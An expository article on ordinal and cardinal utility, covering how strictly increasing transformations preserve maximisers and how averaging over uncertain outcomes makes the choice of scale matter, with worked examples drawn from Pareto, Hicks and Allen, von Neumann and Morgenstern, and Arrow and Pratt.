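# Ordinal and Cardinal Utility: When Rescaling an Objective Changes What an Optimiser Does

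## Objectives, rankings and transformations

In decision theory and economics, an objective is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with larger numbers for better outcomes. Economists usually call it a utility function. An optimiser is anything that compares the available actions and takes one whose outcome has the largest number, such as a shopper, a firm or a search program. Different objectives can rank outcomes in the same order. For example, if V is an objective with only positive values, log V and exp V give the same ranking as V. When every action has a known outcome, an optimiser picks the same action with any of the three. When outcomes are uncertain and the optimiser averages their numbers, its choice can depend on which of the three it uses. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much the numbers mean beyond the ranking they give.

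A gardener has one tomato plant and three places to put it. She knows from years of growing the same variety to expect a harvest of 2 kilograms on the balcony, 4 in the open bed and 9 in the greenhouse. Planting in a given place is an action, and the harvest is its outcome. If she cares only about weight, her objective is the number of kilograms, and she plants in the greenhouse.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, model choice without uncertainty using the same components: a set of actions, a set of consequences, a function that assigns a consequence to each action, and a utility function on the consequences. Only some of the actions are feasible on a given occasion, and a rational decision-maker chooses a feasible action whose consequence has the highest utility. They add that the model is useful only if the person's preferences stay the same when the feasible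 set changes. For example, if the greenhouse is full, the gardener chooses the open bed, but her objective is unchanged.

V denotes the goal, the function that measures how good an outcome really is, and U denotes a proxy function that an optimiser may maximise instead.

In *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, Osborne also distinguishes a maximiser, which is the choice that does best, from the maximum, which is the value it reaches. A problem can have several maximisers but at most one maximum. For the gardener, the greenhouse is the maximiser and 9 is the maximum. If she takes logarithms (natural ones, here and below), the maximum drops to 2.20 but the greenhouse is still the maximiser.

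### Ordinal and cardinal scales

A function f is an increasing transformation if f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. An affine transformation of an objective V has the form aV + b, with a > 0, and changes only the unit and the zero point. Every affine transformation is increasing, but some increasing transformations, such as log and exp, are not affine.

An objective is ordinal if it carries only a ranking, so any increasing transformation leaves its meaning unchanged. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, warns that readers easily forget this. If a person's payoffs for three actions a, b and c are 0, 1 and 100, we can conclude only that she prefers c to b and b to a. We cannot conclude that she likes c far more than b or hardly distinguishes b from a, because the payoffs 0, 100 and 101 represent her preferences equally well. In an MIT lecture on utility, de Neufville made the same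 point with the objective x₁²x₂. If one combination of x₁ and x₂ scores 50 and another scores 30, we can conclude that the first is better, but not that it is 67% better or that the gap of 20 means anything, because the logarithm of the formula would rank all combinations the same way with different gaps.

A cardinal objective specifies ratios of differences as well as a ranking, and only affine transformations preserve both. Temperature in degrees is the standard example. If three days are at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, the rise from the second to the third is twice the rise from the first to the second. In Fahrenheit the days are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees, with rises of 18 and 36, so the ratio is still two. But "the third day was twice as hot as the second" holds only for the Celsius numbers, since 104 is about one and a half times 68. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement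 in Science* attributes this to the zero of the Celsius scale, which is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) lists cardinal utility with temperature and calendar dates as measurements on an interval scale. So "twice as good" is meaningless even for a cardinal objective. At most, such an objective supports comparisons of differences, such as "the improvement from A to B is twice the improvement from B to C".

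The general idea that a scale's type depends on which transformations leave it intact goes back to the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. His ordinal scale remains intact under any increasing function. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that the mineral is harder. His interval scale, which matches "cardinal" as used here, remains intact only under transformations of the form ax + b. As a quick test, he suggests that a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed. Squaring the three Celsius readings of 10, 20 and 40 gives 100, 400 and 1600, which preserves their order but makes the second rise four times the first instead of twice.

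A few lines of algebra show why affine transformations are the only ones that pass. Suppose W keeps both the ranking and every ratio of differences in V. Fix two outcomes p and q with different values. For any outcome x,

(W(x) − W(p)) / (W(q) − W(p)) = (V(x) − V(p)) / (V(q) − V(p)).

Solving for W(x) gives W(x) = aV(x) + b, where a is (W(q) − W(p)) / (V(q) − V(p)) and b is W(p) − aV(p). Since W ranks p and q as V does, a is positive. Two values and the ratios together determine all the other values.

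### The invariance proof

Let B be any set of available actions, each with one known outcome, and let V(a) be the value of action a's outcome. If f is strictly increasing, then V and f(V) have the same maximisers on B.

Because f is strictly increasing, x > y implies f(x) > f(y), x = y implies f(x) = f(y), and x < y implies f(x) < f(y). Hence x ≥ y if and only if f(x) ≥ f(y). An action a* in B maximises V on B when V(a*) ≥ V(a) for every a in B, which is equivalent to f(V(a*)) ≥ f(V(a)) for every a in B. V and f(V) therefore have the same maximisers on B. This holds for any set B, including infinite ones, and if V has no maximiser on B, neither does f(V).

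Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, call it well known that a strictly increasing transformation of an objective preserves its optimal points, and people who solve optimisation problems routinely use this result to replace an awkward function with a convenient one. One of their examples is minimising log(1 + x²), which is not convex and so is unsuitable for many standard methods. Applying exp turns it into 1 + x², which is convex and has its minimum at the same point. Osborne takes the logarithm instead, which turns a product of powers into a simple sum.

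### What the proof requires of f

The function f must be strictly increasing, so it cannot cap the score. If a gardening app records harvests only up to 4 kilograms, the open bed and the greenhouse both score 4, and an optimiser that uses this score has no basis for choosing the greenhouse, although it yields 5 kilograms more. Rounding can similarly hide smaller differences.

A cap never removes a best action x* from the set of maximisers. Osborne's short proof has a single step, which also holds for a capped score: if no available action beats x* before the transformation, none beats it afterwards. The converse fails because actions that were worse than x* can tie with it under the cap. This happens only when two or more available actions with different values reach the cap, so it depends on which actions are available. An exercise in Osborne's game theory text has this structure. The payoffs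 of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 4, and a second function gives them 0, 0 and 8. When c is available, it maximises both functions. Without c, only b maximises the original function, while a and b tie under the second.

Strictness is also necessary for the result to hold on every set of actions. If f is not strictly increasing on the values that V takes, there are two such values x < y with f(x) ≥ f(y). If the only available actions are one worth x and one worth y, maximising V selects only the second, while maximising f(V) selects the first or ties them. Neussel and Stein use the same two-option construction in their proof for problems with several objectives.

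The function must also be defined for every value V can take. Suppose the gardener counts money instead of kilograms, and the balcony, open bed and greenhouse bring her −3, 0 and 6 euros after costs. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so it gives no score for the balcony or the open bed, and if the greenhouse were full she would have no scores at all. She can fix this by adding a constant before taking logs. Adding 4 gives scores of 0, 1.39 and 2.30, which are in the right order. A larger constant would change the spacing but not her choice among known outcomes. Squaring is defined for every number, but the square falls as V rises towards zero from below. It turns −3, 0 and 6 into 9, 0 and 36, which ranks the balcony above the open bed.

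### Transforming the whole and transforming the parts

The proof applies f to the final value of an outcome. Many objectives are sums, and applying f to each part before adding can produce a different ranking, although it is easy to assume the two are equivalent. Suppose two flats each have a score for location and a score for size, and the objective is the sum of these scores.

| | Location | Size | Sum | Log of the sum | Sum of the logs |
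|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.22 |
| Flat B | 1 | 12 | 13 | 2.56 | 2.48 |

B has the higher sum and therefore the higher log of the sum, as the proof guarantees, but A has the higher sum of logs. The choice changes even though both flats have known scores and the logarithm is strictly increasing on all of them. This happens because adding the logs gives the log of the product, which is 25 for A and 12 for B. Taking the log of each score changes the rate of exchange between location and size. On the original scores, B's lead of 7 in size outweighs A's lead of 4 in location. After the logs, B's lead in size shrinks to 0.88, which is less than A's lead of 1.61 in location.

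A transformation that grows steeper favours lopsided options instead. If both of A's scores are raised to 7, A wins on the plain sum by 14 to 13, but B wins on the sum of squares by 145 to 98.

Even changing the unit of one part alone can do this. Multiplying only the location scores in the original table by 10 makes A win by 55 to 22. An affine transformation of the parts is safe when every part has the same multiplier a. The constants may differ, because the new total is still a times the old total plus a fixed number, which is an affine transformation of the whole.

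Some comparisons still hold when each part undergoes its own increasing transformation. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. Flat A dominates a flat with scores of 1 and 5, and still does after any increasing transformations of location and size. Neussel and Stein call the options that nothing dominates efficient, and they prove that separate increasing transformations of the parts leave the set of efficient options unchanged. They also prove that the only smooth transformations that do this for every problem are these and ones that also reorder the parts. Flats A and B are both efficient before and after taking logs, so the choice between them depends on how scores on one part are weighed against scores on the other.

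A later paper by the same two mathematicians, *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026), shows that transforming the parts of an objective can also prevent an option from winning under any choice of weights. They treat the parts as costs, where lower is better, and prove that smooth increasing transformations are guaranteed to keep every option that is best under some choice of weights only if each transformation is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the cost rises. The logarithm is not convex. Consider three options with costs of (1, 9), (5, 5) and (9, 1). With equal weights, all three tie at 10. After taking logs, the totals are 2.20, 3.22 and 2.20, so the middle option loses. It also loses under all other weights, because its weighted cost is 1.61 times the sum of the weights, while one of the outer two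 always costs at most 1.10 times that sum. An optimiser that searched by varying the weights would therefore never find the middle option, although neither of the others dominates it.

Totals of this kind are common, as when a planner adds up benefits over people or a firm adds up profits over years. Expected utility is also a total, because it sums the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A transformation of V inside it therefore applies to each outcome's utility before the sum is taken. Anyone who forms such a total uses the numbers for more than ranking outcomes, and needs a reason to choose one set of numbers over another that gives the same ranking. The views below differ on whether such a reason exists and, if so, where it comes from.

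## The view that only the ranking matters

Ordinalists hold that an objective contains nothing beyond its ranking, so any numbers in the right order are as good as any others. The view grew out of the theory of consumer demand, which explains how much of each good a person buys at given prices and income. Economists first built that theory on amounts of utility, but between about 1900 and 1940 Vilfredo Pareto, Eugen Slutsky, John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt it on each person's ranking of the combinations of goods she could buy.

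### Demand theory before and after Pareto

In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained the value of a good by its marginal utility, the extra utility a person gets from a little more of it. Moscati (2005) recounts in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* that Jevons and Walras assumed each good adds its own utility to the total, however much the person has of the others, and each further unit adds less than the one before. These assumptions imply that people buy less of a good when its price rises. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth made the more realistic assumption that the utility of one good can depend on the quantity of another, but this conclusion then no longer follows.

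Edgeworth also invented the indifference curve, a line through all combinations of two goods that a person values equally. He took utility as known and derived the curves from it. Pareto started from the curves instead. In a note to his *Manual*, which *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory* reproduces, he describes indifference lines as "given directly by experience" and derives the market equilibrium from them.

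Mornati's *Vilfredo Pareto* (2020) traces the idea to a talk that Pareto prepared for a student association in Lausanne in December 1898. Pareto argued in it that a person knows whether a move from one combination of goods to another makes her better or worse off, even though nobody can measure by how much. An observer can draw one of her indifference curves by asking which combinations are exactly the same to her, without asking why. Pareto later compared her tastes to a book in which each page lists combinations she finds equally good and the pages run in order of preference. The numbers he attached to the curves were arbitrary except for their order.

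Pareto never fully reworked his own economics to fit this view. Slutsky did so in 1915, in a highly mathematical article that had little influence for years, and Hicks and Allen rediscovered much of it in the 1930s.

### How f′ cancels

Suppose a shopper has 24 euros to spend on cheese at 6 euros a kilogram and bread at 1.50 euros a loaf. The objective V = xy represents her ranking of the possible purchases, where x is kilograms of cheese and y is loaves of bread.

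Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, define the marginal rate of substitution as the quantity of one good that just compensates a person for losing a small unit of the other. Let Vₓ be the rate at which V rises with x when y stays fixed, and Vᵧ the rate at which it rises with y when x stays fixed. Small changes dx and dy leave her on the same indifference curve if Vₓdx + Vᵧdy = 0. The bread that makes up for a small loss of cheese, per kilogram lost, is therefore

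−dy/dx = Vₓ / Vᵧ.

If we replace V with f(V), where f has a positive derivative f′, the chain rule gives the partial derivatives f′(V)Vₓ and f′(V)Vᵧ. The factor f′(V) cancels from their ratio.

The partial derivatives of xy are y and x, and those of log x + log y are 1/x and 1/y. The ratio is y/x in both cases. The sum of logs is log V, a transformation of the whole objective. If the shopper has 2 kilograms of cheese and 8 loaves, the derivatives are 8 and 2 with the first objective and 0.5 and 0.125 with the second. With either objective, she would accept bread for cheese at a rate of 4 loaves per kilogram.

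At market prices, a kilogram of cheese also trades for 4 loaves, since 6 / 1.50 = 4, and 2 kilograms and 8 loaves cost 24 euros, so she buys this combination. If she valued a kilogram of cheese at more than 4 loaves, she could do better by buying more cheese and less bread. If cheese falls to 3 euros, the price ratio is 2, and she buys 4 kilograms and 8 loaves. An economist who knows her indifference curves can predict both purchases without knowing which f to use. The invariance proof already guaranteed that xy and log x + log y have the same maximiser. The cancellation also identifies the quantity that determines that maximiser, which an observer can compare directly with prices.

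### What ordinalists removed

Marginal utility on its own still contains f′, so whether it diminishes depends on the choice of f. For a shopper who has 8 loaves, the table shows three objectives that rank all positive combinations of cheese and bread in the same order.

| Objective | 1 kg of cheese | 2 kg | 3 kg | Gain from second kg | Gain from third kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
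| log x + log y | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.18 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| (xy)² | 64 | 256 | 576 | 192 | 320 |

Marginal utility is constant in the first row, falls in the second and rises in the third. In general, the second derivative of f(V) with respect to x is f′(V)Vₓₓ + f″(V)Vₓ². Since f″ can be positive or negative, a suitable f can reverse the sign of the whole expression. The shopper's ranking therefore doesn't determine whether marginal utility diminishes.

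The older definition of complementary goods fails in the same way. Edgeworth and Pareto called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if more of one lowers the marginal utility of the other. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) shows that this test gives different answers for different utility functions with the same ranking. If x and y are the amounts of cheese and bread, the two goods are complementary under xy, unrelated under log x + log y, and competitive under −1/(xy), although all three functions rank the combinations identically. Pareto had proved that the utility numbers were arbitrary but had not drawn this conclusion.

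Hicks, in *Value and Capital* (1939), called for a "purge" of every concept that depends on amounts of utility. He replaced diminishing marginal utility with a diminishing marginal rate of substitution. As a person gives up bread for cheese along an indifference curve, each further kilogram of cheese is worth fewer loaves to her. On the shopper's curve xy = 16, the rate is 4 loaves per kilogram at (2, 8), 1 at (4, 4) and 0.25 at (8, 2), whatever the choice of f.

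Hicks stressed that a diminishing marginal rate of substitution was a new assumption, not a translation of diminishing marginal utility. The marginal utility of both goods can diminish while the marginal rate of substitution rises, if more of one good strongly reduces the marginal utility of the other. He needed the assumption because without it the point where the rate of substitution equals the price ratio may be the worst purchase instead of the best. If the objective is x² + y², both goods are priced at 1 euro and there are 10 euros to spend, the rate of substitution equals the price ratio at (5, 5), but the objective is only 50, compared with 100 at (10, 0). People do settle on mixed purchases, so the assumption must hold at some points. Hicks extended it to all the points he dealt with because this was the simplest hypothesis, and he conceded that it might be wrong.

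With these replacements, Hicks and Allen recovered a precise version of the law of demand. For two goods, a 1% rise in the price of x reduces purchases of x by approximately

kE + (1 − k)σ per cent.

Here k is the share of income spent on x, and E is the percentage rise in purchases of x when income rises by 1%. The last term, σ, measures how easily the person substitutes one good for the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio y/x that goes with a 1% change in the marginal rate of substitution along an indifference curve. All three terms depend on the ranking alone. The shopper has k = 0.5, E = 1 and σ = 1, so the formula gives 1%, which fits the doubling of her cheese purchases when the price halved. Since σ is positive, people can buy more of a good after its price rises only if they buy less of it as they grow richer (E is negative) and this effect outweighs substitution.

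### Why choices seemed to reveal only a ranking

The cancellation shows that demand theory does not need amounts of utility. Ordinalists also claimed that observed choices could never reveal these amounts. Hicks and Allen point out that anything a person does is equally consistent with numbering five successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25.

*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) explains the appeal of this claim by what an observer can learn from a choice. When a person picks one option over the rest, an observer can easily infer that she ranks it highest, but seemingly not how strongly she prefers it. Pareto thought that a theory based on choices was more scientific than one based on feelings, and Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 with the method of "revealed preference", which works from choices directly.

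Hicks also appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that economists do better to leave out amounts of utility because they are unnecessary for explaining markets and unnecessary concepts obscure the problem. He granted that this was no argument against measuring satisfaction for someone with other grounds for doing so, such as a utilitarian philosopher. This position is more defensible than his 1934 claim that Pareto had demonstrated the "immeasurability of utility". Pareto proved only that a ranking of goods cannot single out one utility function. His proof does not rule out using other evidence, such as choices between gambles or people's reports of how much they prefer one thing to another.

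Some present-day ordinalists remove this gap by the way they define utility. According to Mises Wire's *Why Austrians Stress Ordinal Utility*, economists of the Austrian school, which began with Menger, use "more utility" to mean only "would choose over the alternative". Someone can rank Mary as her best friend and Sally as her second-best, but cannot sensibly say that one friendship is 38% larger than the other. If John prefers vanilla to chocolate and chocolate to pistachio, the Austrians think it is meaningless to ask which preference is bigger.

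The economist David Friedman objected that if John ranks vanilla above chocolate and chocolate above pistachio, his preference for vanilla over pistachio must at least be greater than his preference for vanilla over chocolate. The reply in Mises Wire is that "greater" presupposes some underlying magnitude. But Friedman's comparison holds for any numbers that preserve John's ranking, because the gap from pistachio to vanilla contains the gap from chocolate to vanilla. An ordinalist can therefore accept it as an indirect way of stating the ranking. Comparisons depend on the choice of numbers only when the gaps do not overlap, as in Osborne's payoffs of 0, 1 and 100.

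Observed choices alone are not enough to establish even a ranking. Suppose John picks vanilla over chocolate, then chocolate over pistachio, and later pistachio over vanilla. The Austrian explanation is that his preferences changed. If that explanation is always available, an observer can combine separate choices into one ranking only by assuming that tastes stayed the same. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, observe that economics before Pareto rested on theoretical and experimental psychology, and that his reformulation made it a separate science of rational choice. They see the same separation in recent defences of rational-choice theory and argue that its defenders must still say which behaviour the theory covers.

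### When a ranking has a utility function

If we start from the ranking, we have to prove that a utility function can represent it. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a continuous utility function represents any ranking of combinations of finitely many goods that meets three conditions. The ranking must be complete, so that for any two combinations the person prefers one or is indifferent. It must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It must also be continuous, so that if every combination in a sequence is at least as good as B and the sequence converges to A, then A is at least as good as B. The same must hold with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good".

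When more of each good is always better, we can construct a utility function by giving each combination the number t for which the person is indifferent between it and t units of every good. Continuity guarantees that such a t exists. For the shopper, 2 kilograms and 8 loaves are as good as 4 of each, so that combination gets 4. In general, (x, y) gets the square root of xy.

The utility function is unique up to strictly increasing transformations, meaning that these transformations of it, and no other functions, represent the same ranking. If u and w both represent the ranking, we can define f by f(u(A)) = w(A) for every combination A. Two combinations with the same u are equally good and so have the same w, so f is well defined. A combination with a higher u is better and so has a higher w, so f is strictly increasing.

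Some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function. Suppose a person always prefers the combination with more cheese, however small the difference, and considers bread only when the amounts of cheese are equal. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, and it is not continuous. The person prefers 5.1 kilograms of cheese without bread to 5 kilograms with one loaf, and the same is true of 5.01 kilograms, 5.001 kilograms and so on. But the limit of this sequence is 5 kilograms without bread, which the person ranks below 5 kilograms with one loaf.

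No utility function u can represent a ranking in which more cheese is always better and bread only breaks ties. For each amount x of cheese, a loaf is better than no loaf, so u(x, 1) must be greater than u(x, 0), and some fraction lies between the two values. More cheese is better regardless of bread, so the intervals for different amounts of cheese do not overlap, and their fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers x than there are fractions, so no such u exists. If goods come in whole units, the ranking can be represented. With at most 999 loaves, for example, 1000x + y works. Even with continuous amounts, the person can choose the best option from any finite list. An ordinalist can therefore treat the ranking as basic and the utility function as a convenience that is usually, but not always, available.

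### Three tenets

Baccelli and Mongin divide ordinalism into three claims:

- Utility only represents preference.
- Preference only ranks options.
- Choice only reveals that ranking.

The first claim alone does not make utility ordinal, though people often infer that it does. Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and also regards the step from water to tea as larger than the step from tea to coffee. Scores of 0, 3 and 4 for water, tea and coffee represent both facts, while scores of 0, 1 and 4 keep the ranking but misrepresent the steps. Some increasing transformations are therefore wrong, even though utility here only represents her preferences. All of them are equally good only if preference is nothing but a ranking, as the second claim states, so the two claims together make utility ordinal. The second claim also implies the third, because choices cannot reveal a strength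 of preference that does not exist.

| View | Utility only represents preference | Preference only ranks | Choice only reveals the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinalism | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Oskar Lange and Franz Alt, 1930s | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Patrick Suppes, from the 1950s | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Expected utility, read as measuring attitudes to risk | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
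| Expected utility, read as measuring strength of preference | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Decision rules that use only the ranking of outcomes under uncertainty | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Earlier economists who treated utility as a feeling of satisfaction rejected the first claim. Lange and Alt held that people can compare differences between options and know these comparisons through introspection, while Suppes looked for such comparisons in choices. Moscati (2013) dates the present notion of cardinal utility to 1909–1944, when ordinalism was also gaining acceptance, so the usual story that ordinal utility displaced an older cardinal one is misleading. Moscati's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* (Bocconi University) links the classical idea of measurement to numerical ratios, a stricter standard than the cardinal scales described above, which preserve only ratios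 of differences.

Expected utility has two rows because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from a ranking of gambles in 1947, allowed both readings. On the first reading, all three ordinalist claims hold for gambles, but the outcome utilities that are averaged are still fixed up to affine transformations.

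## The view that the numbers matter once outcomes are uncertain

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a ranking, as the ordinalists did, but theirs covered gambles as well as outcomes. A gamble is an action whose possible outcomes each have a probability. They proved that anyone whose ranking of gambles meets four conditions ranks them by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes. These utilities are cardinal, so anyone who accepts the conditions has a reason to prefer one set of numbers to another that ranks the outcomes in the same way.

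### Four axioms and a theorem

The first two conditions, or axioms, are completeness and transitivity, which Debreu also assumed for combinations of goods. The other two apply to any gambles L, M and N. A sure outcome counts as a gamble that gives that outcome with probability 1.

- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some chance of L, with N otherwise, is exactly as good as M.
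- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if a chance p of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of M, with N otherwise. This holds for every N and every p above zero.

Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that the person would refuse even the smallest risk of it, whatever she could win.

The argument relies mainly on independence. Suppose a person prefers tea to water, and a fair coin will decide whether she gets juice instead. Independence implies that she prefers "juice on heads, tea on tails" to "juice on heads, water on tails". The usual argument is that on heads she gets juice either way, and on tails she gets the drink she prefers. She never gets both drinks, so the juice gives her no reason to change her mind about tea and water. It might if she drank them together, since juice could spoil the taste of tea, just as having more of one good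 can lower the marginal utility of another.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) state the theorem in *Outside options and risk attitude*. A complete and transitive ranking of gambles is a ranking by expected utility if and only if it satisfies continuity and independence. Two utility functions produce the same ranking of gambles if and only if each is an affine transformation of the other.

### Measuring utility with gambles

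The proof also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose a person likes coffee best, tea next and water least. We give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, and offer her a choice between tea for sure and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the gamble, and at p = 0.3 she takes the tea. By continuity, she is indifferent at some probability in between, and there is only one such probability because independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of coffee. If this probability is 0.6, tea has a utility of 0.6.

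A gamble that yields coffee with probability 0.1, tea with probability 0.5 and water with probability 0.4 shows why she must average these numbers. She finds tea as good as a 60% chance of coffee and otherwise water, so by independence she finds the gamble equally good if we replace the tea with that chance. Her total chance of coffee is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is also the expected utility of the original gamble, and otherwise she gets water. On this scale, the expected utility of any gamble is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. Since she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she prefers a higher expected utility.

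The values of 0 and 1 were arbitrary, but they were the only arbitrary values. Suppose the expectation of some other function w also matches her ranking of gambles. Since she is indifferent between tea and the 60% gamble,

w(tea) = 0.6 w(coffee) + 0.4 w(water).

If w gives water 10 and coffee 30, it must give tea 22, so w is 20 times the original utility plus 10. The same argument works for any outcome, so only positive affine transformations are possible. They also leave her choices unchanged, because the expectation of aV + b is a times the expectation of V, plus b. Utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 would rank the three drinks correctly but wrongly predict that she would refuse to swap tea for an 80% chance of coffee.

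Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose average a person maximises. This definition does not settle whether utility also measures how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

### Three gambles and three choices

Suppose an optimiser can take one of three actions. A gives V = 3 for sure, B gives 1 or 6 with equal probability, and C gives 8 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The table shows the averages of V, log V and exp V for each action.

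| Action | Expected V | Expected log V | Expected exp V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | **1.10** | 20 |
| B | **3.5** | 0.90 | 203 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.21 | **301** |

An optimiser chooses B if it maximises expected V, A if it maximises expected log V and C if it maximises expected exp V, although all three functions rank the four outcomes (V = 1, 3, 6 and 8) in the same order. Under exp V, the outcome 8 counts for about 2,981 and the outcome 1 for about 2.7, so C's 10% chance of 8 outweighs what A and B offer.

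We can rescale the three objectives so that outcome 1 has a utility of 0 and outcome 8 has a utility of 1, as with water and coffee. Under each objective, an action is then as good as a gamble that gives 8 with probability equal to the action's expected utility, and 1 otherwise.

| Objective averaged | Utility of 3 | Utility of 6 | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.1 |
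| log V | 0.528 | 0.862 | 0.528 | 0.431 | 0.1 |
| exp V | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.1 |

All three objectives value C at 0.1, since C gives a 10% chance of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst. They differ only in where they place 3 and 6 between the worst and best outcomes. The choice between A and B depends on whether the step from 3 to 6 is larger than the step from 1 to 3. It is 1.5 times as large under V, 0.63 times as large under log V and about 22 times as large under exp V. The two steps don't overlap, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which is larger.

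If the optimiser learns how B and C would turn out before it chooses, it makes the same choice under all three objectives. It picks C if C would give 8, B if B would give 6 and C would give 1, and A if both would give 1. In each case it compares three known numbers, so the invariance proof applies. The objectives lead to different choices only when the optimiser has to choose before it knows the outcomes.

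### Transforming the average or averaging the transform

Let E[V] be the expected value of V. The log of this average is 1.10 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.53 for C, and its exponential is 20.1, 33.1 and 5.5. B ranks first on both, as it does on E[V] itself. The invariance proof covers every strictly increasing f applied this way, because each action has a single average. It does not cover the average of f(V), where f is applied to the parts of a sum, as it was with the two flats.

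Baccelli and Mongin use this difference to clarify what the theorem proves about cardinal utility. If E[u] represents a person's ranking of gambles, then so does exp(E[u]), so the number assigned to each gamble is only ordinal. The numbers assigned to outcomes are cardinal, but only for someone who has already decided to average them. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility function relatively cardinal, meaning unique up to affine transformations within a given format of representation. An absolutely cardinal function would be unique in this way without that restriction.

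For example, someone might choose between gambles by expected log V. The exponential of expected log V is the geometric average of V, found by raising each outcome's V to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. It is 3 for A, the square root of 6 (about 2.45) for B, and 8 to the power 0.1 (about 1.23) for C. We can describe her as maximising either the ordinary average of log V or the geometric average of V. Both descriptions fit all her choices, but they give the outcomes different numbers, and neither set is an affine transformation of the other.

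Economists after the Second World War disagreed about whether von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the old cardinal utility, created a new kind of cardinal utility or only produced another ordinal function. William Baumol wrote in 1958 of "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". Baccelli and Mongin think much of the dispute arose because the participants missed the distinction between relative and absolute cardinality. Those who called the function ordinal overlooked that u obeys a much stricter uniqueness condition than a utility function for known outcomes. If an optimiser ranks gambles by the ordinary average of their outcome utilities, any transformation of those utilities that is not affine changes its ranking of some gambles.

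### Concave transformations and risk aversion

The logarithm moved the choice to the sure action because log is concave, meaning that its slope never rises. The exponential moved it to the action least likely to pay off because exp is convex.

Jensen's inequality states that if f is concave, then E[f(Y)] ≤ f(E[Y]) for any uncertain quantity Y. To prove it for smooth functions, let m be the average of Y and draw the tangent to f at m. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

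f(Y) ≤ f(m) + f′(m)(Y − m).

When we average both sides, the last term is zero because the average of Y − m is zero. For action B, the average of the logs is 0.90 and the log of the average is 1.25. The inequality reverses for a convex function.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that is as good as the gamble. For B it is 3.5 if we rank gambles by expected V, 2.45 by expected log V, and 5.31 by expected exp V. Someone who ranks gambles by expected log V would therefore give up B, which yields 3.5 on average, for a sure 2.5, and so is risk-averse with respect to V.

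The mathematician John Pratt and the economist Kenneth Arrow developed −u″/u′ as a measure of how risk-averse a utility function u is, where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) relates this measure, for utility of money, to the risk premium, the amount of expected money a person would give up to avoid a risk. For utilities written as functions of V, the measure is 0 for V itself, 1/V for log V and −1 for exp V. Doubling all utilities doubles u″, so dividing by u′ is needed to remove the unit. Any f′ cancelled in the marginal rate of substitution, but only a constant multiplier cancels here, so affine transformations, and no others, leave the measure unchanged.

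Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that for two increasing, smooth utility functions u and v, the following statements are equivalent:

- v is an increasing concave transformation of u.
- The Arrow–Pratt measure of v is at least as high as that of u at every outcome.
- The certainty equivalent of every gamble is at most as high under v as under u.

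If v = f(u), differentiating twice gives

−v″/v′ = −u″/u′ − (f″/f′)u′.

Since f′ and u′ are positive, the last term raises the measure exactly when f″ is negative, so the first two statements are equivalent. If f is concave, and c and d are the certainty equivalents of a gamble under v and u, Jensen's inequality gives v(c) = E[f(u)] ≤ f(E[u]) = f(u(d)) = v(d), so c ≤ d. Crawford adds the equivalent statement that when investors with concave utility divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher expected return, the more risk-averse investor never puts more into the risky asset.

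Although economists usually state the result for money, Curello and colleagues show that it holds for outcomes of any kind. The person with utility v is more risk-averse if v ranks outcomes as u does and, whenever x is worse than y and y is worse than z,

(v(z) − v(y)) / (v(y) − v(x)) ≤ (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(y) − u(x)).

These ratios of differences are the only information a cardinal objective adds to a ranking. They determine how likely z must be before a person will give up y and risk ending up with x.

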